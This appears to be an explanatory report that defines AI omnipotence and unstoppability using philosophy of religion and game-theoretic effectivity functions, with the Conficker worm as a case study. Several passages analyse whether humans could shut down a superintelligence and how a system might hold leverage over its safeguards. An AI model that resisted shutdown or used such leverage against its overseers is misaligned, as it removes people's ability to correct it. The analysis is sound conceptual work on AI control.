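# Omnipotence relative to humans: what it means to say that an AI could not be stopped

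## What "omnipotent" and "unstoppable" mean

Superintelligence means a hypothetical AI system far more intelligent than any human. Writers on AI risk disagree over how much power such a system would have and whether humans could control it. Some describe its power in terms close to those theologians use for God. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has said in interviews that superintelligent AI will be "something approaching absolute power", according to *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for lay readers. Others answer that no machine could come near omnipotence. The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in *2023*, an essay from 2026 despite its title, that intelligence is "neither omniscience nor omnipotence". A reply to Ball, *what if superintelligence is just weak*, objected that omnipotence "was never the requirement", since an AI only has to be better than humans to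 endanger them.

Writers often add that no one could stop a superintelligence. Legg wrote in a comment on an online forum that for a superintelligent machine on a mission, "there is very little that can stop you". Legg allowed one exception, another superintelligent entity, perhaps even one that created the universe, and thought that this gave such a machine a reason to ponder whether God exists. So the machine in the comment has no rival among humans, but it is not all-powerful. Even this may overstate its power, because something can be impossible to stop and still have very little power. People can't stop the tides, for example, but they don't conclude from this that the tides are all-powerful.

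### Omnipotence in philosophy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* (2002) distinguishes two senses of the word. In one sense, an omnipotent being can bring about any state of affairs, including necessary and impossible ones. Descartes seems to have thought of God's power this way. Aquinas and Maimonides held that this idea is incoherent, and the encyclopedia reconstructs a defence of their view. If an agent could bring about a shapeless cube, then a shapeless cube would be possible, but shapeless cubes are impossible. Nor could an agent bring it about that cubes have shapes, because bringing something about requires making a difference to it, and cubes have shapes whether or not anyone acts. The defence relies on the principle that if someone has the power to bring something about, it is possible that they bring it about. Most people will find this principle hard to deny,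 though the philosopher Earl Conee has denied it in order to keep the unlimited sense.

On the other sense, omnipotence is maximal power: no being could exceed the overall power of an omnipotent one. It does not follow that a maximally powerful being can do everything that any other agent can do. A weaker agent might be able to bring about some particular thing that the stronger one cannot, and still be weaker overall. Maximal power is already a comparative notion, and the encyclopedia describes it with that very word. The comparison simply takes in every possible being. To ask about omnipotence relative to humans is to keep the comparison and shrink the class to one species. (The philosopher Peter Geach's "almighty", which concerns power over all things, is a different notion again.)

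In this report, literal omnipotence means the power to bring about any possible outcome, which is the unlimited sense with the impossible taken out. Some contingent states of affairs are still beyond an omnipotent agent. The encyclopedia's examples include that a raindrop fell, since no one has power over the past, and that a snowflake falls and no omnipotent agent ever exists. If no prior causes settle free choices, an omnipotent agent also could not bring it about that Plato freely decides to write a dialogue. An "outcome" should therefore be a course that events may still take, described in a way that leaves open who produces it.

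The same entry distinguishes power from ability by defining power as ability plus opportunity, so a being with every skill but no chance to use them would not be omnipotent. *Superintelligence FAQ* unintentionally illustrates this. It compares a superintelligence facing humans to humans facing lions, which humans dominate about as completely as possible, but concedes that lions would tear apart a single human dropped among them without tools. That human would be as intelligent as ever but would lack the opportunity that a civilisation provides.

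### Superintelligence as a measure of cognition

Superintelligence is usually defined by cognitive performance, not power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the debate's vocabulary, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. An older wording of his includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Social skills bring the definition closer to power, since a persuasive mind can get others to act for it, but the standard is still performance at cognitive tasks. A system could meet it while sitting in an airtight chamber deep in a cave with no internet connection. The FAQ considers this case and answers that such a system would be useless until people acted on its advice, for instance by manufacturing a cancer drug it had designed, and that acting on its advice would give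 it a way to affect the world. That may well be right, but it is a separate argument about the system's opportunity to act and doesn't follow from the definition.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, observed that people often assume without argument that a superintelligence's power would be "practically unbounded". They define a superintelligence as an entity that has arbitrarily high cognitive ability or arbitrarily large computing resources but still obeys the laws of physics. They chose this definition, which is stronger than Bostrom's, because any limits on such an entity also apply to anything less intelligent. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption in Bostrom's book that a large gain in intelligence would bring a correspondingly large gain in power, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion of the book's chapter on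 cognitive superpowers.

Davis's objection leaves open how large the gain in power would be, but it shows that the step from one to the other needs support. Bostrom has a separate term, "decisive strategic advantage", for an advantage large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Barta, in a philosophy paper on the analogy between gods and machines, likewise distinguishes the "godly" property of being all-powerful from the "godlike" counterpart that a superintelligence might have.

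### What it is to guarantee an outcome

Game theory provides a way to compare powers exactly without measuring anyone's intelligence. A game, in the bare form needed here, consists of some players, the strategies open to each, and a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of strategies. An effectivity function lists, for each player or group of players, the sets of outcomes within its power. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced such functions in 1982 to study voting in committees, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) gives the version that matters for present purposes. Write C for a group of players and X for a set of outcomes. Then

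A set of outcomes X is in E(C) if and only if the group of players C has a strategy that leads to an outcome in X whatever strategies the other players use.

In the words of Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, the group "can guarantee an outcome in X".

The order of the clauses means that C must choose a strategy first, and that one strategy must work against every reply. It is not enough that, for each reply, C has some strategy that would have worked. In the game Matching Pennies, two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails, without seeing the other's. A player who could peek could always produce a match. Since neither can peek, neither can guarantee a match or a mismatch.

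Anyone who can guarantee a result can also guarantee any weaker claim that follows from it. For example, whoever can guarantee that a bridge opens in June can guarantee that it opens by the end of the year. Guarantees also have a property that game theorists call regularity: if one side can guarantee X, the other side cannot guarantee that X fails. Otherwise each could play its winning strategy, and the result would have to lie both inside X and outside it. Philosophers make a version of this argument about two supposedly omnipotent agents, one trying to move a feather and the other trying to keep it still. At most one of them can succeed, so at most one is omnipotent. The encyclopedia's entry on omnipotence holds that power includes opportunity, so the loser cannot be called omnipotent on the ground that it has the ability and lacks only the opportunity. The game-theoretic definition has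 the same consequence, because it counts only strategies that succeed whatever the others do.

Whether an AI can be stopped also depends on who acts together. *Reasoning About Power in Games* uses the example of the Treaty of Rome's voting rules for the six founding members of the European Economic Community, which applied from 1958 to 1973. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, and a proposal from the Commission needed twelve votes to pass. No country could pass or block a proposal alone, but the three largest together could do either. Similarly, "no company could switch it off", or even "no government could", is a much weaker claim than "humanity could not", because a larger group can always guarantee at least as much as any smaller group inside it, and sometimes much more.

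### Three definitions

None of the works named above uses effectivity functions to define what it means for an AI to be all-powerful relative to humans, and the application below is this report's own. It models a game with two players, the AI system (S) and humanity acting together (H), and treats the rest of the world as fixed. E(S) contains whatever the system can guarantee. E₀(H) contains whatever humanity could have guaranteed in a world without the system.

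| Term | What the system can guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Literal omnipotence | Any outcome that is possible at all | For every possible outcome w, the set {w} is in E(S) |
| Omnipotence relative to humans | Every outcome that humanity acting together could have secured without the system | Everything in E₀(H) is also in E(S) |
| Unstoppable | That it keeps operating | The set of outcomes in which the system keeps operating is in E(S) |

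Literal omnipotence implies the other two, because a system that can bring about any possible outcome can keep itself operating and can secure anything that humans could have secured. It would also leave humans unable to guarantee anything that was not bound to happen anyway.

Omnipotence relative to humans is far more modest. A system could have it without being able to outrun light or forecast next year's weather to the hour, because humanity can't do these things either. It could also have it and be helpless against a second machine, which is the exception in Legg's comment. But the condition is stricter than maximal power in one respect. Maximal power is a matter of total power, so a maximally powerful being may lack some particular power that a weaker one has. Omnipotence relative to humans allows no such gaps. A system would lack it if there were even one outcome that humanity could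 have secured without the system and could now prevent the system from securing.

If all lions coordinated perfectly, they could ensure that no lion ever bit a person, simply by not biting. Humans can ensure the same thing, though by harsher means such as cages. Both lions and humans could also wipe out the antelope on some plain. By this standard, humanity is close to omnipotent relative to lions, even though humans can't do everything.

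Without the system, humanity could have secured the outcome that people govern themselves with no AI involved. No AI can secure that outcome, so if it counted, omnipotence relative to humans would be impossible for a trivial reason. Similarly, an omnipotent agent cannot bring it about that a snowflake falls and no omnipotent agent ever exists. The restriction on outcomes avoids this problem by requiring that their descriptions leave open who produces them. As a result, the definition does not cover self-government, which is among the things that many people would most want to keep.

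If a system were omnipotent relative to humans, humans could no longer settle any yes-or-no question that they could have settled either way without it. This follows from a result in *Beyond Ability*, by the computer scientist Wang (2026). A group has full control over a question if it can guarantee either answer, and full inability if it can guarantee neither. Wang proves, by applying regularity twice, that whenever one side has full control, the other has full inability. The system would have full control over every question that humans could otherwise have settled either way, so humans would have full inability over those questions. People might still get the answer they want if the system is aligned, meaning that its aims are the ones its makers intended, but nothing they could do would guarantee it.

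It is less clear whether such a system would also be unstoppable. Humans must be unable to switch it off before it has secured the outcome it aims for, or it could not guarantee that outcome. But the condition allows them to switch it off afterwards. The system only has to be able to guarantee outcomes that humanity could have secured in a world without it, and "the system keeps operating" is not one of them. In practice, the system may still be nearly unstoppable, because many outcomes worth securing, such as a century without war, might require it to run for as long as they last.

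Power can also change over time. The usual models in this branch of logic give each state of the world its own effectivity function, so a player may be able to guarantee something at one moment and not at the next. Philosophers have solved the paradox of the stone in a similar way. An omnipotent agent can make a stone too heavy for her to move if she can lose her omnipotence. She makes the stone, moves it, gives up her omnipotence, and from then on cannot move it. An AI system might instead gain power over time. Its developers may have a sure way to stop it on the day they switch it on but none a year later, so any claim that an AI is unstoppable must include the time at which it is meant to hold.

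### Having no sure way to stop a system

People who call something unstoppable often mean only that they know of no sure way to stop it. That is weaker than the definition in the table, which requires the system to have a sure way to keep going. If it has one, regularity implies that humans have no sure way to stop it, but the converse is false. For example, a program might choose one of two servers to sit on each night, while its owners can wipe one server a night. Neither side has a move that is certain to succeed, as in Matching Pennies. If both sides choose at random, the program has a one in two chance of lasting the night and roughly a one in a thousand chance of lasting ten, so it would be odd to call it unstoppable.

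The two readings are equivalent in games that game theorists call "determined". *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017), a paper on computer-checked proofs, includes a lemma that a two-player game is determined if and only if, for every set of outcomes, either one given player can enforce that set or the other can enforce its complement. In a determined game, therefore, "humans cannot guarantee a shutdown" implies "the system can guarantee that it keeps running". When a game is not determined, the cause is often hidden moves or simultaneous choices, and a contest between people and a program they are trying to remove would probably contain plenty of both.

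### A system that no one can stop and that decides nothing

Suppose a program controls an irrigation system and nobody can switch it off. Farmers can set it to water the northern fields (A) or the southern ones (B), and it follows the setting. The program also has choices of its own, such as which of two computers to run on, but these don't affect where the water goes.

| | System chooses s1 | System chooses s2 |
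|---|---|---|
| Humans choose h1 | It runs and does A | It runs and does A |
| Humans choose h2 | It runs and does B | It runs and does B |

Every cell contains "it runs", so the system is unstoppable. Humans can guarantee A by choosing h1 and B by choosing h2, while the system can guarantee neither. In Wang's terms, humans have full control over where the water goes and the system has full inability. If the farmers could have watered either set of fields by hand in a world without the program, the program is not omnipotent relative to humans, let alone literally omnipotent. It would keep running on either computer, so its unstoppability does not come from anything it does.

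Two changes to the rule that decides between A and B show how little the word "unstoppable" settles.

| What decides between A and B | The system can guarantee | Humans can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The human choice | That it runs | That it runs, A, B |
| The system's choice | That it runs, A, B | That it runs |
| Whether the choices match (h1 with s1 or h2 with s2 gives A, otherwise B) | That it runs | That it runs |

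When the system's choice decides the outcome, humans have lost all say over the water. If A, B and whatever follows from them were all that humans could have secured, the system is omnipotent relative to them within this small world. When the outcome depends on whether the choices match, humans can no longer guarantee an outcome, and neither can the system. People arguing about AI can easily overlook this last case and assume that the machine gains any power humans lose.

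Wang concludes that containing an AI system takes more than ensuring that it cannot force a breach of its safeguards, because the system might still be able to guarantee that no breach occurs and use that ability as leverage. Whether it has leverage depends on whether others can guarantee the same without it. When a system can prevent a breach but not force one, Wang's analysis leaves open whether they can. The program has nothing to bargain with if the farmers can keep the valley from flooding by themselves, but if they cannot, they depend on it even though it has no power to cause a flood.

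## Beings that never fail and can do little

A being that nobody can thwart may still be weak. Philosophers of religion noticed this while trying to define God's power, because several attractive definitions also fit creatures that no one would worship.

### Almighty and omnipotent

Geach (1973), in *Omnipotence*, distinguishes two English words for the power that believers ascribe to God. He uses "almighty" to mean having power over all things. This is the word in the creeds, and it goes back through Latin to the Greek *pantokrator*. He reserves "omnipotent", which is more common in formal theology, for the ability to do everything. He thought that Christians had to believe God is almighty because they trust God's promises, and a God without power over all things might promise sincerely and then be unable to deliver. For the same reason, he thought they must not believe that God can do everything,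 since a God who could do everything could break a promise.

Geach lists marks of almightiness but does not strictly define it. On his account, no creature can compete with God in power, even unsuccessfully. All power comes from God, and a creature keeps its share only as long as God wills. Nobody can deceive or frustrate God, and God never tries to do something and fails. Geach adds that God's power and will are inseparable, so God cannot will to do what God cannot do.

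That last remark raises a problem. A being that wills only what it can do will never fail, however little power it has.

### The demon and the demiurge

In *Who is almighty?*, Kodaj (2019) took up Geach's recommendation but argued that the marks do not yield a workable definition. Being stronger than everyone else in one's world is not enough, since the others may be feeble, as in a world of snails. Geach's wording excludes the strongest snail because it requires having no competitors, and the snail has competitors even if they always lose. But a being alone in its world would meet that requirement even if it could do very little.

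Kodaj describes two beings that never try and fail, yet neither is almighty. The Solitary Demon wills only to go on existing, and he does, with nobody frustrating him. If he is alone in his world and owes his existence to no one, he even passes the test about the source of power, since no power in his world comes from anyone else. The Puny Demiurge has small powers and never attempts anything that exceeds them. (A demiurge, in Plato, is a craftsman god who shapes the world.) Suppose he made everything else in his world, which is a few pebbles. Then the pebbles get all their powers from him and cannot obstruct him.

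Someone could defend Geach by saying that God could not have failed, which distinguishes him from a Demon who happens to want little but might have wanted an orchard and not got it. But a Demon that by nature could not want anything else, or a Demiurge that by nature could not attempt more than it can do, would also succeed in every possible situation, and each would still be able to do almost nothing.

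Reichenbach (2025), in *The Virtue of Understanding God as Almighty*, defends Geach and answers the objection about beings with few wants by requiring two conditions together. An almighty being can do what it wills, and no other being has or exercises power unless the almighty one grants or permits it. An anonymous reviewer pressed Reichenbach on the first condition, which has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, God can bring about whatever God in fact wills. On the strong reading, this holds for anything God could possibly will. The weak reading leaves open that God might have willed something and found it too difficult.

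The reviewer also suggested a reply, which Reichenbach considers, that an omniscient being knows what it can do and would be irrational to will anything else. But this is equally true of the Puny Demiurge, who may know his own limits perfectly. Reichenbach instead drops the strong reading, arguing that nobody can settle what God would have done in cases that never arose. His account then depends on the second condition, which is enough only if it covers possible beings as well as those that happen to exist. Reichenbach says that it does, and that the power of the Almighty extends over everything "actual or potential". The Solitary Demon then fails the condition if some other being could have existed with powers that the Demon did not give it.

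### The power to give and take away powers

Kodaj's own definition starts from this relation to other beings. Almightiness, as Reichenbach reports it, is the power to determine what concrete beings are like and what powers they have. Kodaj calls it a second-order power because it is a power over powers. Its holder can grant and revoke a thing's contingent powers, which are those it could have lacked. The holder can do the same with categorical properties, which are roughly features, such as shape, that concern what a thing is like rather than what it can do. Kodaj holds that a being with this power could create and destroy contingent things at will and work miracles.

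The definition does not depend on success or failure, so never failing does not help the two weak beings meet it. The Demon cannot give anything a power or take one away. The Demiurge may have made his pebbles, but he cannot make them burn or sing.

Omnipotence under this definition also does not depend on how many different things a being can do. Reichenbach, following Kodaj, contrasts a person who can paint, sing, dance and excel at sports with one who can decide what other people are able to do. Kodaj thinks religious people care about the second kind of power, because they pray to God or fear God for what God can do to their lives, not for God's versatility. Since the definition concerns only this kind of power, he claims, it avoids the puzzles about omnipotence. God's inability to sin, for example, does not make God less almighty, because it has nothing to do with granting or revoking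 powers.

Graham Oppy describes a case that seems to threaten any such view. A very powerful and perfectly good being creates a second being with all of its powers but none of its goodness. The second can do everything the first can do and wicked things besides, so it could come to dominate its maker. Reichenbach replies that Oppy compares the two only by what each can bring about, and that they remain unequal in the source of their power, because the creature has only what its maker gave it and continues to allow. This reply works as long as the maker can take the powers back. If the maker gave up that ability too, it would stop being almighty in Kodaj's sense, but Kodaj's definition does not require an almighty being to remain almighty.

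The word "contingent" raises a different problem. Some philosophers hold that the basic constituents of nature have their powers essentially, so that nothing could be an electron without repelling other electrons. On this view, even an almighty being could not remove this power from an electron without it ceasing to be an electron. The being could still destroy the electron and replace it with something that lacks the power, which is probably enough for a believer.

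### Omnipotence as a perfect will

Pearce and Pruss (2012), in *Understanding omnipotence*, went back to the word that Geach wanted to give up. They observe that human power has two kinds of limit. People are not wholly free in what they will, and they often cannot carry out what they have willed. An omnipotent being would have neither limit. It would have perfect freedom of will and perfect efficacy of will, and they define efficacy as follows:

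x has perfect efficacy of will if and only if, for every proposition p, □(x wills p □→ x intentionally brings about p).

The box alone means "necessarily", and the box with an arrow means "if the first were true, the second would be". So in every possible situation, if x willed that it rain, it would rain, and x would have made it rain on purpose. "Every proposition" includes impossible propositions and those that x could never will.

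A being called McEar shows why those last cases need special treatment. Alvin Plantinga described him in 1967, and Richard La Croix later named him. By necessity, the only thing McEar ever does is scratch his ear. Suppose this is also the only thing he can will, and that he always succeeds. The conditional "if McEar willed to move the Alps, he would move them" is then true on the standard account, which counts any such conditional as true if its first half is impossible. So he would have perfect efficacy of will even though he can only scratch his ear.

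Pearce and Pruss rule this out by requiring that the conditionals be non-trivially true. Their truth has to come from the nature of the being's will, and nothing in the nature of an ordinary ear-scratcher would move the Alps. But efficacy is not enough for omnipotence. Another McEar might have a will that would succeed at anything, yet be unable to form any wish that does not concern his ear. Every one of the conditionals would be non-trivially true of him, but he would lack freedom of will, which is why the definition requires both. The Solitary Demon fails in the same way if he cannot will anything beyond his own survival.

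One objection is that God is not free by this standard either, since traditional theists say that God cannot will that 2 + 2 = 5, and many say that God cannot will evil. Pearce (2017), in *Counterpossible Dependence and the Efficacy of the Divine Will*, answers that many accounts of freedom, on both sides of the dispute about determinism, allow a free agent to be unable to make some choices if the inability comes from the agent's own character in the right way. God cannot will false arithmetic because God is perfectly rational and endorses the truths of mathematics, so they do not constrain God from outside. But someone could also say that ear-scratching is simply McEar's character. To exclude McEar, the definition must add that God's inability is a response to reasons and McEar's is not. This is plausible, but it makes much of the definition depend on an account of perfect freedom.

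Scott Hill attacked the efficacy condition. The condition implies that if God willed every necessary truth to be false, God would bring that about. Hill compares two impossible situations in which God wills this. In one, God fails and only a few necessary truths are violated, while in the other God succeeds and infinitely many are. The first departs less from reality, so by the usual method of judging such conditionals, God would have failed.

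Pearce has two replies. The first is that impossible situations need not obey logic, so there is one in which "every necessary truth is false" is true while each necessary truth also remains true. The second rejects the method. Pearce says that to judge what would follow from an impossible supposition, one should change only what the supposition changes and then work out the consequences from the laws about what makes what the case. Supposing that God wills something absurd means supposing that God is not perfectly rational, but it leaves the efficacy of God's will unchanged, so the absurd thing would happen. Hill also asked what would follow if God willed to lack perfect efficacy. Pearce accepts that if God willed to lack it at all times, God would both have it and lack it. On this view, contradictions are impossible because God is essentially rational.

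Sarah Adams raised a more basic problem. Omnipotence, on any account, requires a will that nobody can thwart, and whether anyone can thwart it seems to depend on who else exists. Yet theists have traditionally held that God is omnipotent by nature, not because he lacks rivals. Pearce responds by asking why human wills fail. When a golfer wills to sink a putt, the willing can only cause a series of separate events involving the putter, the ball and perhaps the wind, and something may interfere with them. Pearce proposes that an omnipotent being's willing grounds its fulfilment rather than causing it, in the way that a lump of clay grounds the statue made from it. Just as the statue is nothing over and above the clay, the fulfilment is nothing over and above the willing, so a rival cannot intervene between them.

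Humans may have a will of this kind over a few things. Pearce suggests that choosing to form a resolution may ground the fact that one is resolved. A being with such a will over its own resolutions and nothing else would never fail, and it would hardly be stronger than the Demiurge. Pearce therefore requires the grounding will to be universal, with no limit on its objects. The proposal makes the created world nothing over and above an act of God's will, which sounds like pantheism. Pearce answers that a statue is still a different thing from its material, since Michelangelo made the *David* but not the marble.

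Leftow describes a case that challenges both Geach and Pearce. God could rationally try to do something God knows to be impossible, if the attempt served some purpose other than success. If trying to do something counts as willing it, then a perfect being could will something that does not come about. A defender of the efficacy condition would probably have to deny that trying to do something is willing it, and say that God wills the attempt but not the result.

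### The stone

Omnipotence is defined through the will because the simpler definition, that an omnipotent being can perform every possible action, does not work. The best-known reason is the paradox of the stone.

Could an omnipotent being make a stone too heavy for it to lift? If it could not, there is something it cannot do. If it could, there again seems to be something it cannot do, which is lift the stone. Pearce's *Omnipotence*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the second half of this argument is not quite valid. If a being can make such a stone, it follows only that there would be something it could not do if it made one. A being that is omnipotent today could leave the stone unmade and remain omnipotent forever. The paradox therefore threatens only a being that is omnipotent necessarily and at all times. It remains of interest because theists have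 traditionally thought of God in that way.

The problem for the list of possible actions is more serious. Making a thing that one cannot afterwards destroy is a possible action, and Geach notes that some people have done it. In 1963 George Mavrodes tried to dismiss the puzzle by arguing that "a stone that an omnipotent being cannot lift" is a contradictory description, so an omnipotent being need not be able to make one. His argument holds for that description, but "a stone that its maker cannot lift" is not contradictory, and people make something very like one when they pour a large enough block of concrete.

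Geach found a similar slip in a subtler defence, which rephrases "God cannot make a thing that its maker cannot destroy" as "anything that God can make, God can destroy", so that it sounds like praise. The two are equivalent only if the first means that each indestructible thing is one God cannot make. The paradox is about whether God can perform a single feat that creatures sometimes manage, that of making something its maker cannot destroy.

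Other actions cause the same difficulty. An omnipotent being cannot come to know that it has never been omnipotent, though this is easy for everyone else. Flint and Freddoso (1983) point out in *Maximal Power* that Smith cannot say something that only Jones is saying, but this hardly shows that Smith is weak.

The obvious repair is to require that an omnipotent being be able to do only what it is possible for that being to do. This would excuse it from making the stone and from lying, if it could not possibly do them. But philosophers first invented McEar as a counterexample to this definition, since he can do everything that it is possible for McEar to do. Flint and Freddoso say that to call God almighty is to ascribe to God all the power that a being with God's nature can have, and they concede that this is not very informative. Their reading of Geach's "almighty" comes close to the same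 problem, because McEar also has all the power that a being with his nature can have.

Edward Wierenga replies that McEar is impossible, because scratching his ear requires him to be able to move his arm or some other part of his body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with a more capable creature, which has a wide range of powers but is essentially subject to certain laws of nature, so it could never overrule them as an omnipotent agent could. This creature too can do everything that is possible for it. *The All Powerful, Perfectly Good, and Free God* describes a version of the objection that works even if McEar could not exist. It seems true, and not just trivially true, that if McEar existed he would not be omnipotent, so a definition that implies otherwise is in difficulty.

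Many philosophers now define omnipotence by the results a being can bring about rather than the actions it can perform. On the simplest theory of this kind, an omnipotent being could bring about any possible state of the world. This theory handles the paradox of the stone well. "A stone one cannot lift" describes a result only once we specify who "one" is. If "one" is an essentially omnipotent being, the result is impossible, and omnipotence does not require the ability to produce it. If "one" is whoever made the stone, the omnipotent being can arrange for somebody else to make a stone that they cannot lift.

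That solution assumes that an omnipotent being could not give up its omnipotence. Richard Swinburne and Dean Zimmerman think that such a being should be able to limit its own power. Lebens (2023), in *Omnipotence*, disagrees and argues that this ability is a kind of vulnerability.

Definitions that refer to the will treat the stone differently. Reichenbach says that an almighty God need never will to make an unliftable object, and that if God does not will it, nothing follows about God's power. On Pearce and Pruss's definition, the stone resembles Hill's case in which God wills to lose efficacy. If an omnipotent being willed to make a stone that it could not lift, it would succeed. Whether it could will this depends on its freedom and its reason, so the definition does not need a list of possible actions.

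### What another person does freely

The theory that an omnipotent being can bring about any way the world might be has trouble with other people's choices. Julius Caesar could have freely decided not to cross the Rubicon, the river he crossed with his army at the start of a civil war. Could an omnipotent being have brought that about? J. L. Mackie thought so, and based an argument against the existence of God on this view. *A New Free Will Defense* (Pruss, 2002) summarises his argument: it is logically possible that all people always freely do what is right, God can bring about anything logically possible, and a perfectly good God would have been obliged to bring this about.

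Whether an omnipotent being could make Caesar freely stay where he was depends on what freedom is. Compatibilists hold that an act can be free even if earlier causes determined it. Flint and Freddoso say this view raises no special difficulty, since a sufficiently powerful being could give Caesar desires and opportunities that together caused him to stay. Libertarians about free will hold that a free act involves an event that no earlier conditions were sufficient to cause. On this view, if an omnipotent being did something sufficient to make Caesar stay, he would not stay freely. Nobody but Caesar can cause his free decision, and more power would not change this because the obstacle is logical.

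Some have argued from this that omnipotence and human freedom cannot coexist. They reason that if even an omnipotent being could not bring about Caesar's free decision, then Caesar, who was much weaker, could not either, and so was not free. This inference is weak because even a maximally powerful being may lack some particular power that Caesar has. But anyone who gives this reply must give up the theory that an omnipotent being can bring about any possible result. Limiting the theory to results that it is possible for that being to bring about would make McEar count as omnipotent again.

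On Erik Wielenberg's account, a being is omnipotent if lack of power is never even part of the reason it cannot bring something about. Suppose that Hercules is strong enough to lift a stone of any weight, but one stone is too slippery for him to grip. His failure to lift it does not count against his strength. Similarly, the logic of free choice would limit an omnipotent being, but weakness would not. McEar's inability to do anything besides scratch, however, seems to come at least partly from lack of power. Pearce objects in an encyclopedia entry that philosophers have found "lack of power" and "partly because of" hard to analyse, so it is difficult to tell whether the account is consistent.

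Someone can also bring about a free act less directly. In terms that Flint and Freddoso take from Plantinga, someone "strongly actualizes" a result by doing something that, together with the other causes at work, is sufficient for it. Someone "weakly actualizes" another person's free act by putting that person in a situation in which they would freely do it. Their example is a mother who wants her son to choose Rice Krispies for breakfast, so she offers him only Rice Krispies and Raisin Bran, which he hates. She can also weakly actualize the relief of someone's hunger by telling her son about people who have too little to eat, so that he freely gives his allowance to a relief agency. Flint and Freddoso think that an omnipotent being must have as much of this influence as possible, because people ordinarily judge one another's power largely by it.

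This influence works only if there are truths about what people would freely do, such as that Caesar would have stayed for a bribe of fifty talents. On Plantinga's view, no one else can determine whether such a statement is true, or Caesar would not be free. If Caesar would not freely have stayed under any circumstances, even an omnipotent being could not get him to stay freely. Other philosophers deny that such truths exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of the statement that Jessica would freely accept a grant if someone offered it. The offer neither causes nor entails her decision, and it is hard to see what else could connect the two firmly enough to make the statement true.

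Oppy has added that Flint and Freddoso's definition is too generous. Under it, a being that could not itself lift a five-pound stone or paint a barn red might count as omnipotent if it could place other agents in circumstances where they would freely do these things.

Pearce and Pruss's definition also raises a problem about free action, because the efficacy condition covers every proposition. It implies that if God willed that a man named Jones freely mow his lawn tomorrow, Jones would freely mow it, and God would have brought this about. Pearce replies that the condition does not require God to will anything about Jones's lawn. If God leaves the matter open, it can be up to Jones. This reply will probably not satisfy a strict libertarian, because an act guaranteed by someone else's will does not look free, even in the hypothetical case where God does will it. The libertarian could say that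 God cannot will the free acts of others, but would then have to explain why this inability leaves God's will perfectly free.

Reichenbach thinks that almightiness leaves more room for human choice. God can choose to let people decide for themselves, and since God wills this, their bad decisions do not defeat God. Earl Conee objects to the idea of self-limitation, arguing that someone who gives up an option loses an ability, even if they do so by choice. Reichenbach concedes that people often thwart what God intends for them. This seems to conflict with Geach's claim that nobody can frustrate God, but Reichenbach reconciles the two by saying that people can thwart God only with power that God gives them and allows them to use. Kodaj's definition does not require that nobody can frustrate God. A being that is almighty in his sense can give Caesar the power to choose and take it away again,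 and would be no less almighty if it could not make the choice for him.

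## The Conficker worm: a program nobody could eliminate

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Researchers first detected the Conficker worm in November 2008, and it was still running on hundreds of thousands of computers in 2019, years after its makers had abandoned it. It lasted and did little else, like Kodaj's Solitary Demon, who wills only to go on existing. But the Demon had no opponents, while the worm's included Microsoft and much of the computer security industry.

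### The outbreak and the working group

A few weeks before Conficker appeared, Microsoft released an update that protected Windows against it, but about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the update in January 2009. The fullest account of what followed is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security and based on interviews with fifteen participants. Conficker infected computers of the British, French and German armed forces, as well as hospital equipment. One security firm put the peak at 15 million machines. Others thought this too high, though nearly everyone accepted a figure above five million, and a year after the outbreak estimates still ranged from five to thirteen million. The estimates varied widely because researchers had to count internet addresses, and one machine may use several addresses in a week while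 many machines may share one.

The infected computers formed a botnet, a network of machines that someone other than their owners can command. Every day the computers contacted web addresses from a changing list to look for new instructions. Conficker's author could reach them by registering just one address on the list, so keeping the author out required blocking every address.

In early 2009 a group of volunteers set out to do this. The Conficker Working Group eventually listed thirty members, including Microsoft, Cisco, Facebook, IBM, several antivirus firms, the Georgia Institute of Technology, and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names. By late March its mailing list had at least 300 people on it. Many had other full-time jobs and worked on Conficker at night and at weekends. Microsoft also offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author.

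At first the group had to block 250 addresses a day. A new version of the worm then raised the number to 50,000 a day, spread across the national domains of more than a hundred countries. The group had less than three weeks to prepare. Most of the national registries agreed to help, and China's cooperation was easier to get than members had feared. The worm's author did manage to update nearly a million machines in March, helped by human errors that caused the group to miss addresses on two days. The press predicted a catastrophe for 1 April, when the larger list came into use, but nothing happened.

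About a week later, the worm's author used some of the machines for the last known time. For roughly a month they sent spam and showed their owners false virus warnings to sell a fake antivirus program. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) calls this a "low-yield" campaign, which seems too dismissive. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the fake program for $50 to $100 each, though some may have come across it elsewhere. It also reports that in 2011 police arrested several people connected with what investigators considered a $72 million fraud. This was still a small use of a botnet that, as one researcher warned in 2009, might in the worst case disrupt "the Internet itself".

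There are several compatible explanations for why the author did not do more. The working group credits its own blocking. Bekker repeats the journalist Mark Bowden's account that Ukrainian criminals built the botnet for theft, but its size drew so much attention that it was "too hot to use". The Rendon Group adds that the author does not seem to have tried very hard, and several people it interviewed thought that a determined author would eventually have found a gap in the blocking. So the working group may have deterred the author more than it defeated them. Either way, Conficker's limited damage is poor evidence of how much its author could have done.

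### The infections that remained

The group kept the worm's author from controlling most of the botnet, but it did not get rid of the worm. Members who considered cleaning infected machines one of the group's goals described that effort with phrases such as "absolute failure". One member thought the group should never have taken on the cleanup, because it was impossible.

Asghari and colleagues measured how slowly the infections disappeared in 62 countries. They used logs of infected machines' attempts to contact the blocked addresses between February 2009 and September 2014. Nearly a million machines still had the worm at the end. In the median country the number fell by 37% a year, so it halved about every eighteen months. The worm seems to have disappeared more slowly than Windows XP, the ageing system on which many of the infected machines ran, even though people who never thought about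 security would eventually have thrown out their old computers.

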